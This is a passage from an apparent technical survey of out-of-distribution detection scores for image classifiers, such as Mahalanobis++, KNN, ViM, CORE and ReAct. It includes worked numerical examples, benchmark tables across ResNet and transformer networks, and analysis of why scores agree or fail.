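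In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced another failure to the length of the feature vectors. Gaussian features in 1,024 dimensions would have nearly the same length within each class, but in a SwinV2 transformer the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Classes with long, widely scattered features inflate the shared covariance, which makes short feature vectors seem close to a class mean whether or not the inputs are in-distribution.

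Müller and Hein confirmed the effect by rescaling the features of OOD images. Lengthening them made detection easier and shortening them made it harder. Bitterwolf and colleagues had built 17 "unit tests" from simple synthetic images and found that detectors that did well on photographs often missed these supposedly easy cases. The effect explains this, because plain black or single-colour images tend to produce short feature vectors.

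Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring test inputs. On three networks, the plain distance had an FPR95 above 10% in 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 unit tests, while the normalised version never did. Across 44 ImageNet networks, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 on all but three. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers whose feature lengths already varied about as much as the Gaussian model predicts, and the third was a ResNet-50.

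**K-nearest neighbours.** KNN drops the Gaussian model altogether. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) defines it, the detector stores the length-normalised features of the training images and scores a new image by its distance to the $k$-th closest one:

$$\text{score} = -\left\| \frac{h}{\|h\|} - h_{(k)} \right\|.$$

KNN needs no class labels, but it needs the stored training features, which take up about 10 GB for ResNet-50 and the full ImageNet training set. It can also suffer from hubness, where a few stored points in a high-dimensional space become the nearest neighbours of many inputs. An OOD image can then seem close to the training data just because it is near a hub.

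KNN's performance also depends on the size of the stored set. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) tested KNN on a ViT-B/16 with all of ImageNet's training images and with 1% of them, about 13 per class. The AUROC fell from 77.8% to 44.8%, which is worse than guessing. The choice of $k$ may explain part of the drop, because when $k$ is above about 13, the $k$ nearest neighbors must include images from more than one class.

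### A point with a high max-logit far from every class

A network with two features and two classes is enough to show how these scores disagree. The class means are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the features of each class have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The formulas above then give the logits $z_1 = 4h_1 - 8$ and $z_2 = 4h_2 - 8$. The last column below gives the distance from the feature vector, normalised to length 1, to the nearer class direction, (1, 0) or (0, 1).

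| Features | Logits | Max-logit | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Distance after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (8, −8) | 8 | over 99.9% | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (12, 0) | (40, −8) | 40 | over 99.9% | −64 | −24 | 0 |
| (10, 10) | (32, 32) | 32 | 50% | −136 | −8 | 0.77 |

The first point is the mean of class 1. About 95% of that class's images have a first logit between 0 and 16. The second point's max-logit is 40, well above that range, so max-logit and the energy score rate it as clearly in-distribution. The Mahalanobis score flags it as out-of-distribution because it lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean.

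Normalising the lengths undoes this. The second point lies in the same direction from the origin as the mean of class 1, so Mahalanobis++ and KNN cannot distinguish it from that mean. Normalisation helps with real networks because feature length is often misleading there, but it discards the length even when nothing else shows that an input is out-of-distribution.

The relative version can miss outliers like the third point. The class means differ only along the diagonal from (4, 0) to (0, 4), and the third point is far out along the other diagonal. The background distance cancels nearly all of this displacement, so the point gets the same relative score as (2, 2), which lies halfway between the classes.

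### Distance from the decision boundary

fDBD, short for "fast decision boundary based detector", measures how far an input's features are from the point where the classifier would change its prediction. ID features tend to lie further from these boundaries, as Rakotoarivony (2025) notes in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Two classes tie where their logits are equal, so the distance from $h$ to the boundary between the predicted class and class $k$ is

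$$\frac{z_{\text{top}} - z_k}{\|w_{\text{top}} - w_k\|}.$$

fDBD averages this distance over all the other classes and divides the result by the distance from $h$ to the mean of all training features. It therefore needs only that mean from the training data. The numerators are the same logit gaps that LogitGap averages, so fDBD amounts to LogitGap with two geometric corrections.

In the example above, the point (12, 0) lies 8.5 from the boundary and the mean of class 1 lies 2.8 from it, so without the division fDBD would rate the remote point as much more familiar. Dividing by the distance from the overall mean, (2, 2), changes the scores to 0.83 and 1.00. fDBD still can't flag the remote point reliably, because (4, 2), which is only two standard deviations from the mean of class 1, scores even lower, at 0.71.

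### Scores with two signals built in

According to Rakotoarivony, scores based on the classifier's outputs do well on near-OOD inputs but are overconfident on far-OOD ones, while distance-based scores are weak on near-OOD inputs. Several detectors therefore combine both kinds of signal in one formula.

**ViM**, short for virtual-logit matching, adds a pretend class for unfamiliar inputs. From the training features it finds the main subspace, the set of directions that contain most of their variation. The part of a new feature vector outside this subspace is its residual $r$, which should be short for ID images. ViM turns the residual into an extra logit, $\alpha \|r\|$. The constant $\alpha$ makes this logit as large, on average over the training data, as the largest real one. After softmax, the pretend class has the probability

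$$\frac{e^{\alpha \|r\|}}{e^{\alpha \|r\|} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

This probability rises whenever $\alpha\|r\|$ minus the energy score rises. With the sign reversed, ViM therefore ranks inputs exactly as

$$\text{energy score} - \alpha \|r\|$$

does, which is a weighted sum of a logit score and a feature score. The weight comes from the training data and stays fixed even where one of the two signals is misleading. In tests by Yang and colleagues on ResNet-50, ViM's AUROC was 12 points higher than that of the energy score on Textures but 7 points lower on SSB-hard.

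ViM's residual comes from the principal components of the training features, as Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) say in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Yang and colleagues instead say that it lies in the classifier's null space, the directions that no logit depends on. That cannot be right in general, because a ViT-B/16 normally has no such directions and ViM still works on it.

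ClaFR gets its subspace from the classifier's weights, so it needs no training data. It decomposes the weight matrix into singular vectors, keeps enough of those with the largest singular values to account for about 90% of the sum of all the singular values, and measures how much of the length-normalised feature vector lies in the subspace they span. Because the feature vector has length 1, a longer projection always means a shorter residual. Unlike ViM, ClaFR has no separate logit term.

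**NNGuide** multiplies the energy score by a measure of how similar the features are to their nearest neighbours in the training data, so an image with high energy but no close neighbours gets a lower score. When both values are positive, the product ranks inputs exactly as the sum of their logarithms does, so NNGuide also in effect adds two signals. Like KNN, it needs a stored set of training features, and it has some of the same problems. In tests by Yang and colleagues on a ViT-B/16 with 1% of the training data, NNGuide had an FPR95 of 74.8%, against 60.7% for the energy score alone.

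**CORE** splits the feature vector using the weight vector $w_c$ of the predicted class $c$:

$$h_\parallel = \frac{w_c \cdot h}{\|w_c\|^2}\, w_c, \qquad h_\perp = h - h_\parallel.$$

The first part determines the predicted class's logit, apart from its offset. The second part is at right angles to $w_c$ and has no effect on that logit. Yang and colleagues found that the second part tends to point in a characteristic direction for each class. CORE estimates this direction, $m_c$, by averaging $h_\perp$ over training images of the class. It then scores a new image by

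$$\text{energy score} + \cos(h_\perp, m_c),$$

after standardising both terms with their means and standard deviations on the training data. About 13 images per class were enough for ImageNet.

For example, a predicted class might have $w_c = (2, 0, 0)$ and the characteristic direction (0, 1, 0). With zero offset, the feature vectors (3, 2, 1) and (3, −1, 2) both give a logit of 6. Their remainders, (0, 2, 1) and (0, −1, 2), also have the same length, so a score based only on length could not separate them. CORE can separate them because their remainders' cosines with the characteristic direction are 0.89 and −0.45.

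Two parts of a vector can be at right angles for every image and still rise and fall together from one image to the next. The right angle between $h_\parallel$ and $h_\perp$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the two signals fail almost independently, as Yang and colleagues claim it does. The paper also calls the remainder $h_\perp$ "invisible to logit-based methods", but only the predicted class's own logit does not depend on it. The other classes' logits do, and the energy score uses every logit.

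The measured correlations are better evidence. Yang and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between CORE's two terms separately for ID and OOD inputs. The last column below shows how much CORE's AUROC exceeded that of its better term alone.

| Network and training data | Correlation within ID | Correlation within OOD (average) | Gain over the better term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.8 points |
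| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 3.6 points |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.15 | 2.4 points |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.10 | 2.0 points |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.06 | 0.05 | 2.5 points |

The correlations between the two terms are mostly low, but they don't predict how much combining the terms helps. Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's third place among the detectors they tested on the WideResNet to the high correlation there, but combining the terms also helped most on that network.

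They also report a correlation of 0.75 between NNGuide's two signals on ResNet-18, and 0.30 for CORE on the same network with SVHN as the OOD data. The 0.30 is much higher than the 0.08 and 0.07 in the table, probably because it pools ID and OOD inputs. Both signals tend to be high for ID inputs and low for OOD ones, which creates a correlation in the pooled data even if the signals are unrelated within each group. The fair comparison for NNGuide's 0.75 is therefore CORE's 0.30, which still suggests that NNGuide's signals overlap more. These papers don't give comparable figures for the components of ViM or fDBD.

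CORE does worst when the OOD classes closely resemble the training classes, because the remainders of both can point in the same characteristic directions. When a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 was tested with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, CORE's AUROC was about two points below NNGuide's.

### Changing the features before computing a logit score

ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE alter the network's activations or weights and then recompute the logits. They produce no score of their own, so they have to be paired with one, usually the energy score or max-logit, as Rakotoarivony explains. A benchmark result labelled "ASH" therefore normally comes from the energy score computed on altered features.

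The four methods make different changes:

- **ReAct** caps every activation at a threshold taken from the training data, because OOD inputs often produce a few abnormally high activations. With a cap of 4, the features (6, 2, 1, 1) become (4, 2, 1, 1).
- **DICE** changes the last layer's weights. It uses training data to estimate how much each weight usually contributes to its class's logit, and sets the weights that contribute least to zero.
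- **ASH** sets the lowest activations of each input to zero. Its common version, ASH-S, also scales up those that remain.
- **SCALE** removes nothing and multiplies all the activations of an input by one factor, which depends on how its activation is distributed.

ReAct has the most direct link to the energy score. It caps the activations and then computes the energy score from them, so the two scores can differ only on inputs with at least one activation above the cap.

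SCALE multiplies by a factor of $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. If the largest quarter counts as large, $r$ is 10/6, or about 1.7, for (6, 2, 1, 1) and 10/3, or about 3.3, for (3, 3, 2, 2). The factors are about 5 and 28, so SCALE gives a much larger boost to the input with more even activations. The method is based on the observation that activation is often concentrated in a few units for OOD inputs.

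Multiplying all the features by the same factor multiplies every logit by that factor too, apart from the offsets $b_k$. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) use this shortcut in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, LTS, leaves the features alone and multiplies the logits by $S = r^2$ before computing the energy score:

$$\log \sum_j e^{S z_j}.$$

When one class dominates, this is approximately $S$ times max-logit, which is again a product of two signals, one from the logits and one from the distribution of the activations. LTS and SCALE therefore combine signals within a single score, much like NNGuide, but they don't need any training data.

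These methods depend heavily on the type of network. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 replace negative activations with zero, so many activations are zero and a few are large. ASH relies on this pattern. Transformers usually apply layer normalisation to their final features, which centres them so that positive and negative values largely cancel and their sum can be close to zero. Comparing this sum with the sum of the largest activations then no longer measures how concentrated the activations are. On a ViT-B/16, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 37% for ASH, so it usually ranked OOD images above ID ones.

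Changing the features can also change the predicted class. Djurisic and colleagues report a slight loss of accuracy for ASH and SCALE, but taking the prediction from the original logits avoids it. When Rakotoarivony paired several feature-shaping methods with eight scores on ImageNet, every score benefited except the Mahalanobis score. He suggests that shaping distorts the distances that score relies on.

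The table lists what each method reads from the input and what it needs from the training data.

| Method | What it reads from the input | What it needs from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | features | class means and shared covariance |
| Relative Mahalanobis | features | the same, plus an overall mean and covariance |
| Mahalanobis++ | direction of the features | class means and shared covariance after normalising |
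| KNN | direction of the features | stored features |
| fDBD | gaps between logits, distance from the overall mean | overall mean |
| ViM | all logits, length of the residual | main subspace and the constant $\alpha$ |
| NNGuide | all logits, similarity to nearest neighbours | stored features |
| CORE | all logits, direction of the remainder | one direction per class, standardising constants |
| ReAct | logits from capped features | activation threshold |
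| DICE | logits from a reduced set of weights | average contribution of each weight |
| ASH, SCALE | logits from features altered input by input | nothing |

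## How the scores compare on benchmarks

The score that works best on one network can be nearly useless on another. Shin and Kim ran 18 detectors on the ImageNet-1K benchmark of OpenOOD v1.5, as baselines for a signal that they add to other scores. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of nine of these detectors used alone, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second in each cell. Swin-T is a small version of the Swin Transformer.

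| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.0 / 85.2 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
| Max-logit | 68.3 / 83.5 | 76.5 / 89.6 | 75.7 / 84.8 |
| Energy score | 62.4 / 79.0 | 75.9 / 89.5 | 73.2 / 81.3 |
| GEN | 76.3 / 91.4 | 76.9 / 89.8 | 79.0 / 91.0 |
| ViM | 77.0 / 92.9 | 72.0 / 92.6 | 75.3 / 93.3 |
| KNN | 73.9 / 90.7 | 68.6 / 90.3 | 71.4 / 89.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.0 / 92.7 | 55.4 / 74.1 | 75.2 / 91.5 |
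| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9 / 93.3 | 74.7 / 95.1 | 78.9 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 53.2 / 51.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 | 46.5 / 44.6 |

### The same scores on three networks

On ResNet-50, max-logit and the energy score differ by only 0.6 points on near-OOD inputs and 0.1 on far-OOD inputs. On ViT-B/16, max-logit leads the energy score by 5.9 points on near-OOD inputs and 4.6 on far-OOD inputs, and MSP beats both scores.

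This order suggests that OOD images tend to have higher logits below the largest one than ID images with the same max-logit. Raising those lower logits makes an input look more in-distribution under the energy score and less so under MSP. Swin-T shows the same order, but on ResNet-50, MSP is 4.4 points behind max-logit on far-OOD inputs.

Two scores with similar AUROC can have very different false positive rates at a single threshold. On far-OOD inputs with ViT-B/16, MSP's AUROC is only 2.5 points higher than max-logit's, but its FPR95 is 51.7%, compared with 79.2% for max-logit.

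ASH has the highest near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors on ResNet-50. Its far-OOD AUROC drops from 95.7% on ResNet-50 to 44.6% on Swin-T, which is worse than chance. It also did worse than chance on the ViT-B/16 that Yang and colleagues tested. ASH relies on activation patterns that transformers don't usually produce.

Changing the activations sometimes works on transformers, though. ReAct improves on the plain energy score on all three networks, by 1.5 to 6.9 points.

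The Mahalanobis score has the opposite weakness, with a near-OOD AUROC of 79.0% on ViT-B/16 but 55.4% on ResNet-50, where guessing would give 50%. Dividing the feature vectors by their length, as Mahalanobis++ does, raises the AUROC on ResNet-50 by 19 points for near-OOD inputs and 21 for far-OOD inputs, but adds less than one point on ViT-B/16. The plain version therefore fails on this ResNet-50 mostly because of the lengths of its feature vectors, and distance is still informative once they are normalised. Other ResNet-50s may behave differently, since Müller and Hein found one that normalisation did not help.

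Relative Mahalanobis improves the near-OOD result on ResNet-50 slightly more than Mahalanobis++ does, to 76.7%, but reaches only 86.2% on far-OOD inputs. Combining the two does no better on far-OOD inputs. The combination scores 81.2% on Textures, where Mahalanobis++ alone scores 98.3%, probably because subtracting the background distance removes much of what makes these images stand out.

Mahalanobis++ is the most reliable of the 18 detectors across the three networks and both kinds of OOD input. It is never more than 3.5 points behind the best detector for each case, while every other detector is at least 4.9 points behind in at least one case. This result is encouraging for Mahalanobis++, but three networks with one set of weights each are too few to establish a general ranking.

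### Averages over datasets

The near-OOD and far-OOD averages hide further changes of order. These are the AUROCs, in per cent, of four scores on ResNet-50:

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 72.5 | 80.4 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| KNN | 59.5 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 97.5 | 86.7 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 78.6 | 89.4 | 98.0 | 90.5 |
| ASH | 72.9 | 83.5 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 93.3 |

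KNN's far-OOD average is slightly higher than max-logit's, but only because it does better on Textures. Max-logit is ahead on the other four datasets, including by 13 points on SSB-hard. For OOD inputs that look like iNaturalist's plants, max-logit is the better choice on this network, despite its lower far-OOD average.

The better detectors differ little in AUROC on SSB-hard. The highest AUROC is about 73% on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and MSP is within a point of that on ResNet-50. Many SSB-hard images contain ImageNet objects, so a better score can raise AUROC only slightly.

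The scores differ more on NINCO, which excludes such images by design. With ViT-B/16, MSP has an AUROC of 78.1% on NINCO and relative Mahalanobis has 87.2%. On SSB-hard the two are less than four points apart.

### Statistical ties between detectors

A table of averages doesn't show which differences are reliable, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for groups of detectors that they could not tell apart statistically. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on each of four smaller datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They also varied the training method.

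To grade the shift, they measured each OOD dataset's distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the datasets into near, mid and far. These groups don't depend on how badly existing detectors do, whereas OpenOOD's definition of "near" for ImageNet partly does.

The comparison uses risk-coverage measures instead of AUROC. A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among accepted predictions changes as the threshold accepts more inputs. Because the values of these measures vary widely between datasets, the comparison ranks the detectors from best to worst for every combination of OOD dataset, training data, training method and measure. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, Conover's test compares the detectors in pairs.

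The pairwise results can sort detectors into overlapping groups. For example, if the test separates detector A from C, but not A from B or B from C, the groups are {A, B} and {B, C}. If A has the best average rank, {A, B} is the top group.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't correct the pairwise tests for the number of comparisons. When they applied a correction as a check, every top group kept all its members, but some detectors outside a group might have joined it. The results are therefore better evidence that a detector belongs in a top group than that it doesn't.

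The top groups changed with the network, the degree of shift and the task:

- For finding the classifier's own mistakes, simple scores based on the softmax probabilities did best on both networks.
- For near-OOD inputs on the convolutional network, the strongest scores were those that measure a margin in the logits, such as max-logit and the energy score.
- As the shift grew on the convolutional network, scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive. Examples are NNGuide, fDBD and CTM, which compares a feature vector's direction with a typical direction for each class.
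- On the fine-tuned ViTs, the top groups consisted mainly of scores that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features, as ViM's residual does.

Shin and Kim's ImageNet results partly show the same pattern for convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, ViM is 4.4 points behind max-logit on near-OOD inputs and 3.0 points ahead on far-OOD inputs. Only the ViT was pretrained, so either pretraining or architecture could explain the difference between it and VGG-13.

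Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the detector rankings to the networks' features. They measured how close each network was to neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class shrink towards their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the weight vector of each class lines up with its mean. Scores based on class directions or decision boundaries did better on more collapsed networks. Across training methods, differences in this geometry correlated with differences in the detector rankings, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70.

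A model fitted to the VGG-13 results then shortlisted detectors for each ResNet-18 from the geometry alone, without using any OOD data for that network. Regret was the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available. On average, it was 55–80% lower than when the strongest single detector was used everywhere.

This comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best detector on the list, even if no one knows which one that is. Adding detectors to a list can lower its regret but never raise it. Still, the result suggests that the geometry helps rule out poor choices.

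### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Researchers once had reason to hope that the choice of score would hardly matter if the classifier was good enough. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that on small benchmarks, a classifier's accuracy on its known classes had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. They then made a simple classifier more accurate through longer training, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing, which replaces all-or-nothing target probabilities with softer ones. With max-logit as its score, this classifier set new records on four of six benchmarks.

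The relationship was weaker on ImageNet, where the correlation across architectures was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the training classes and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99. A ViT didn't fit the trend, but its pretraining data included categories from the "unknown" sets.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested the idea on 56 ResNet-50 networks that were all trained on ImageNet and differed only in their training recipes. They ran 21 detectors on each network. Their eight OOD datasets included the five in OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark, plus handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the synthetic unit tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues.

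Among networks no more accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), higher accuracy went with better detection (Spearman correlation 0.38). Most of these networks came from adversarial training, which makes a network resist deliberately altered images but lowers its accuracy. The correlation was −0.08 among networks above 76.2% and 0.04 across all networks. Each network contributes many results to these correlations, so their very small p-values overstate how certain they are.

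A correlation of −0.08 suggests a steady, slight decline, but individual recipes vary much more than that. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives each network's accuracy and its mean AUROC over all detectors and OOD datasets. These are some of the figures:

| Training recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55% | 70.62% |
| Original recipe | 76.19% | 89.07% |
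| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

AugMix, which trains on mixtures of several distorted versions of an image, is more accurate than the original recipe and has the highest mean AUROC of all 56. The most accurate network, TorchVision 2, has the second-lowest mean AUROC. The two recipes from timm, a library of image models, differ by only 0.01 points in accuracy but by nine points in AUROC. Accuracy is therefore a very poor predictor of detection performance among networks at least as accurate as the original ResNet-50.

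The training recipes that hurt detection most tend to compress the features. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and TorchVision 2 uses both along with label smoothing and other techniques. With these recipes, the largest logits fall into a narrower range and overlap more between ID and OOD images. On iNaturalist, the FPR95 of max-logit rises from 30.6% with the original recipe to 57.7% with MixUp, 70.9% with CutMix and 77.5% with TorchVision 2.

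ReAct degrades even more. Its FPR95 rises from 16.8% with the original recipe to 88.6% with TorchVision 2, which is close to chance. The architecture is the same in both cases, so we can't assume that a failure on a transformer is due to its architecture. The three networks in Shin and Kim's comparison also differ in how they were trained.

Accuracy does help some scores directly. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy. AUROC is an average over ID inputs, so it splits exactly into a part for correctly classified images and a part for misclassified ones:

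$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}.$$

Krumpl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.7% for MSP on correctly classified images and 67.7% on misclassified ones. If these two figures stayed fixed, five more points of accuracy would raise MSP's overall AUROC by about 1.2 points. The same gain in accuracy would help KNN little, because its AUROC was 89.1% on correctly classified images and 84.0% on misclassified ones. It would not help GRAM, which had an AUROC of 89.7% on both. GRAM is a 2020 detector that compares statistics of the activations in several layers with those of the training data. A training recipe that also changes the features can easily cancel the small benefit to MSP.

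The findings of Vaze et al. and Krumpl et al. can both be right. Within the ResNet family, accuracy usually rises because the networks get larger, whereas Krumpl et al. kept the size fixed and changed the training recipe. Vaze et al. also explained their result through calibration, which is how well a classifier's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Later evidence gives this explanation little support, since the correlation between calibration error and AUROC over the 56 networks was only −0.17 and came mostly from the adversarially trained ones.

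Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from each source. The kind of OOD data accounted for 34%. The interaction between network and detector, meaning how well particular pairs suited each other, accounted for 21%. That is more than the average differences between networks (10%) and between detectors (7%) combined. When they left out near-OOD data, on which most detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to about a third.

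SCALE had the best average rank across the 56 networks, but it was only 5.15 out of 21. SCALE did very well with the original training recipe and much less well with some others. GRAM had an average rank of 6.54 and varied less between recipes. For networks trained with strong regularization, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, relative Mahalanobis and GRAM. Results were similar for four ViT-B/16 networks trained in different ways. These networks were more accurate than most of the ResNets but no better at detection, and the detectors that reshape activations again lost the most.

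### No overall winner

In his own tests, Rakotoarivony found that at least nine methods each ranked in the top three for at least one combination of network and dataset. He gives this as a reason to combine several scores in an ensemble.

However, the lack of an overall winner does not prove that combining scores helps. Suppose detector X is better on one network and detector Y on another, and on each network the weaker detector's score is the stronger one's plus random noise. Adding the two scores would then normally do worse than using X on the first network and Y on the second, because the sum contains noise that the stronger score doesn't have.

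A combination can beat the best single score on a given network only if the other score adds information about the inputs that the best one gets wrong, and benchmark averages can't show whether it does.

Rakotoarivony also shows theoretically that, under certain assumptions, multiplying scores together makes the gap between the mean ID score and the mean OOD score at least as large as the largest gap for any single score. A larger gap doesn't guarantee a better detector, since multiplying a score by 10 makes its gap ten times larger without changing the ranking or the AUROC.

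Combining scores can still help protect against choosing the worse one. The user of a new network usually has no OOD data to test whether X or Y is better, and in the example above the sum would at least do better than the weaker of the two. This is a smaller benefit than beating the best single score, and it isn't guaranteed either, because adding a score that ranks many inputs the wrong way round, such as ASH on Swin-T, can make a good score worse.

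## Why scores from one network tend to agree

A second score can correct the first only on inputs that the two rank differently, and scores computed from one network tend to rank inputs alike for several reasons. One is the equation that links MSP, max-logit and the energy score. Others are the length of the network's feature vectors, the feature directions that don't affect its last layer's output, and what the network learned in training.

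### Longer features raise every logit score

*A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) splits each logit into lengths and an angle:

$$z_k = \|w_k\| \, \|h\| \cos(w_k, h) + b_k.$$

The cosine measures how closely the features point in the direction of class $k$'s weight vector. The feature length $\|h\|$ is the same for every class, so without the offsets $b_k$, doubling it doubles all the logits:

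| Feature length | Logits | Max-logit | Energy score | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 0.5) | 4 | 4.077 | 92.6% |
| 2 | (8, 2, 1) | 8 | 8.003 | 99.7% |
| 4 | (16, 4, 2) | 16 | 16.000 | over 99.99% |

Max-logit, when positive, rises with the length of the feature vector. The energy score rises at a rate set by the softmax-weighted average of the logits, which is close to max-logit when the prediction is confident. MSP rises too, because a longer vector widens the gaps between the logits. So if two images have feature vectors that point in the same direction, all three scores normally rank the image with the longer vector higher. The three scores move together more closely when the lengths vary more from image to image.

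A score that grows with feature length is useful only if ID images tend to have longer features. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested two parts of max-logit as separate scores: the feature length and the largest cosine between the feature and a class's weight vector. Max-logit is the product of these two, up to a constant, if the offsets are left out and the weight vectors of all classes are equally long. Zhang and Xiang say the lengths are almost equal once training has converged.

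The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, over six OOD datasets for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 in several ways. A standard classifier computes its logits from the dot products of the features and the class weights, while a cosine classifier uses only the cosines of the angles between them during training. Focal loss gives more weight to hard training images, and center loss pulls the features of each class towards their mean.

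| Classifier and loss | Largest cosine | Feature length | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, usual loss | 81.8 | 56.9 | 81.0 |
| Standard, focal loss | 81.5 | 43.9 | 80.2 |
| Standard, center loss | 79.0 | 64.9 | 79.0 |
| Cosine, usual loss | 84.1 | 76.4 | 82.5 |
| Cosine, focal loss | 90.9 | 69.9 | 83.4 |
| Cosine, center loss | 77.4 | 89.9 | 89.6 |

Feature length alone is barely better than guessing with ordinary training (first row). It still multiplies every logit, so it makes max-logit and the energy score agree without making either much more accurate. With focal loss and a standard classifier, OOD images have longer features than ID images more often than not. In the last row, however, length separates ID from OOD images much better than the cosine does. The length that these scores share can therefore be mostly noise or mostly signal, depending on how the network was trained.

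How well a score performs can also depend on the dataset. In a plot for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Zhang and Xiang's length score stays above 80%, far better than it does on CIFAR-100 with the same kind of training.

Their method, Decoupling MaxLogit (DML), replaces the product with a weighted sum:

$$\text{DML} = \lambda \times \text{largest cosine} + \text{feature length}.$$

They put both terms on a common scale and then choose $\lambda$ by how well the sum detects images of random noise. For the first network in the table, DML raised the AUROC from max-logit's 81.0% to 82.3%, which is only half a point above the cosine alone. On ImageNet it raised the AUROC from 86.6% to 87.3% and lowered FPR95 from 61.2% to 54.7%, but on CIFAR-100 FPR95 worsened by about one point. Separating the two parts helps, but only a little when one of them is weak.

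Zhang and Xiang also attribute the difference between MSP and max-logit mainly to length, because softmax removes much of the information about it. This fits the formula, but max-logit isn't always the better score. On their network with focal loss and a standard classifier, MSP had an AUROC of 82.1% and max-logit had 80.2%.

Feature scores depend on the length of the feature vector in different ways. KNN and Mahalanobis++ divide out this length, so it cannot make them agree with max-logit. Length may make the plain Mahalanobis score disagree with max-logit. Müller and Hein found that short feature vectors can seem close to a class mean and so get a high score, whereas short vectors tend to have a low max-logit.

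### Changes that no logit registers

No score computed only from the logits can detect a change in the last layer's null space, the feature directions at right angles to every class's weight vector. Combining several such scores therefore does not help detect that change.

Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with weight vectors $w_1 = (2, 0, 1)$ and $w_2 = (0, 2, 1)$ and no offsets. The direction $(1, 1, -2)$ is at right angles to both. Let the mean of class 1 be $(3, 1, 4)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. An OOD image has the features

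$$(3, 1, 4) + 2 \times (1, 1, -2) = (5, 3, 0).$$

Both feature vectors give the logits (10, 6).

| Score | Class mean (3, 1, 4) | OOD image (5, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 10 | 10 |
| Energy score | 10.018 | 10.018 |
| MSP | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Largest cosine | 0.877 | 0.767 |
| Mahalanobis | 0 | −24 |
| Distance to the class mean after normalising | 0 | 0.89 |
| CORE's cosine term | 1 | −0.22 |
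| Energy score after ReAct with a cap of 4 | 10.018 | 8.127 |

The OOD image lies almost five standard deviations from the class mean, but none of the first three scores changes. The cosine falls because the added component turns the vector away from $w_1$. The same component also lengthens the vector from 5.10 to 5.83, and the two effects cancel exactly in max-logit.

Mahalanobis and KNN can detect the change because they compare the whole feature vector with the training features. ViM can detect it if the direction lies outside the main subspace of those features. If the training features vary a lot in that direction, ViM may miss the change and Mahalanobis will give it less weight. CORE detects it here because it uses a part of the features that includes the null space. ReAct still uses a logit score, but it caps the 5 at 4 before the logits are computed, so the two images get different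 energy scores.

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) proved that an OOD image and an ID image have the same free energy if their features differ only by a vector in the null space. The proof shows that all their logits are equal, so their max-logit and MSP scores are equal too.

A null space is guaranteed only if the network has more features than classes. The dimension of the null space is the number of features minus the rank of the weight matrix, and the rank cannot exceed the number of classes. With 1,024 features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Swin-B has a null space of at least 24 dimensions, far fewer than ResNet-50's. ViT-B/16 normally has no null space.

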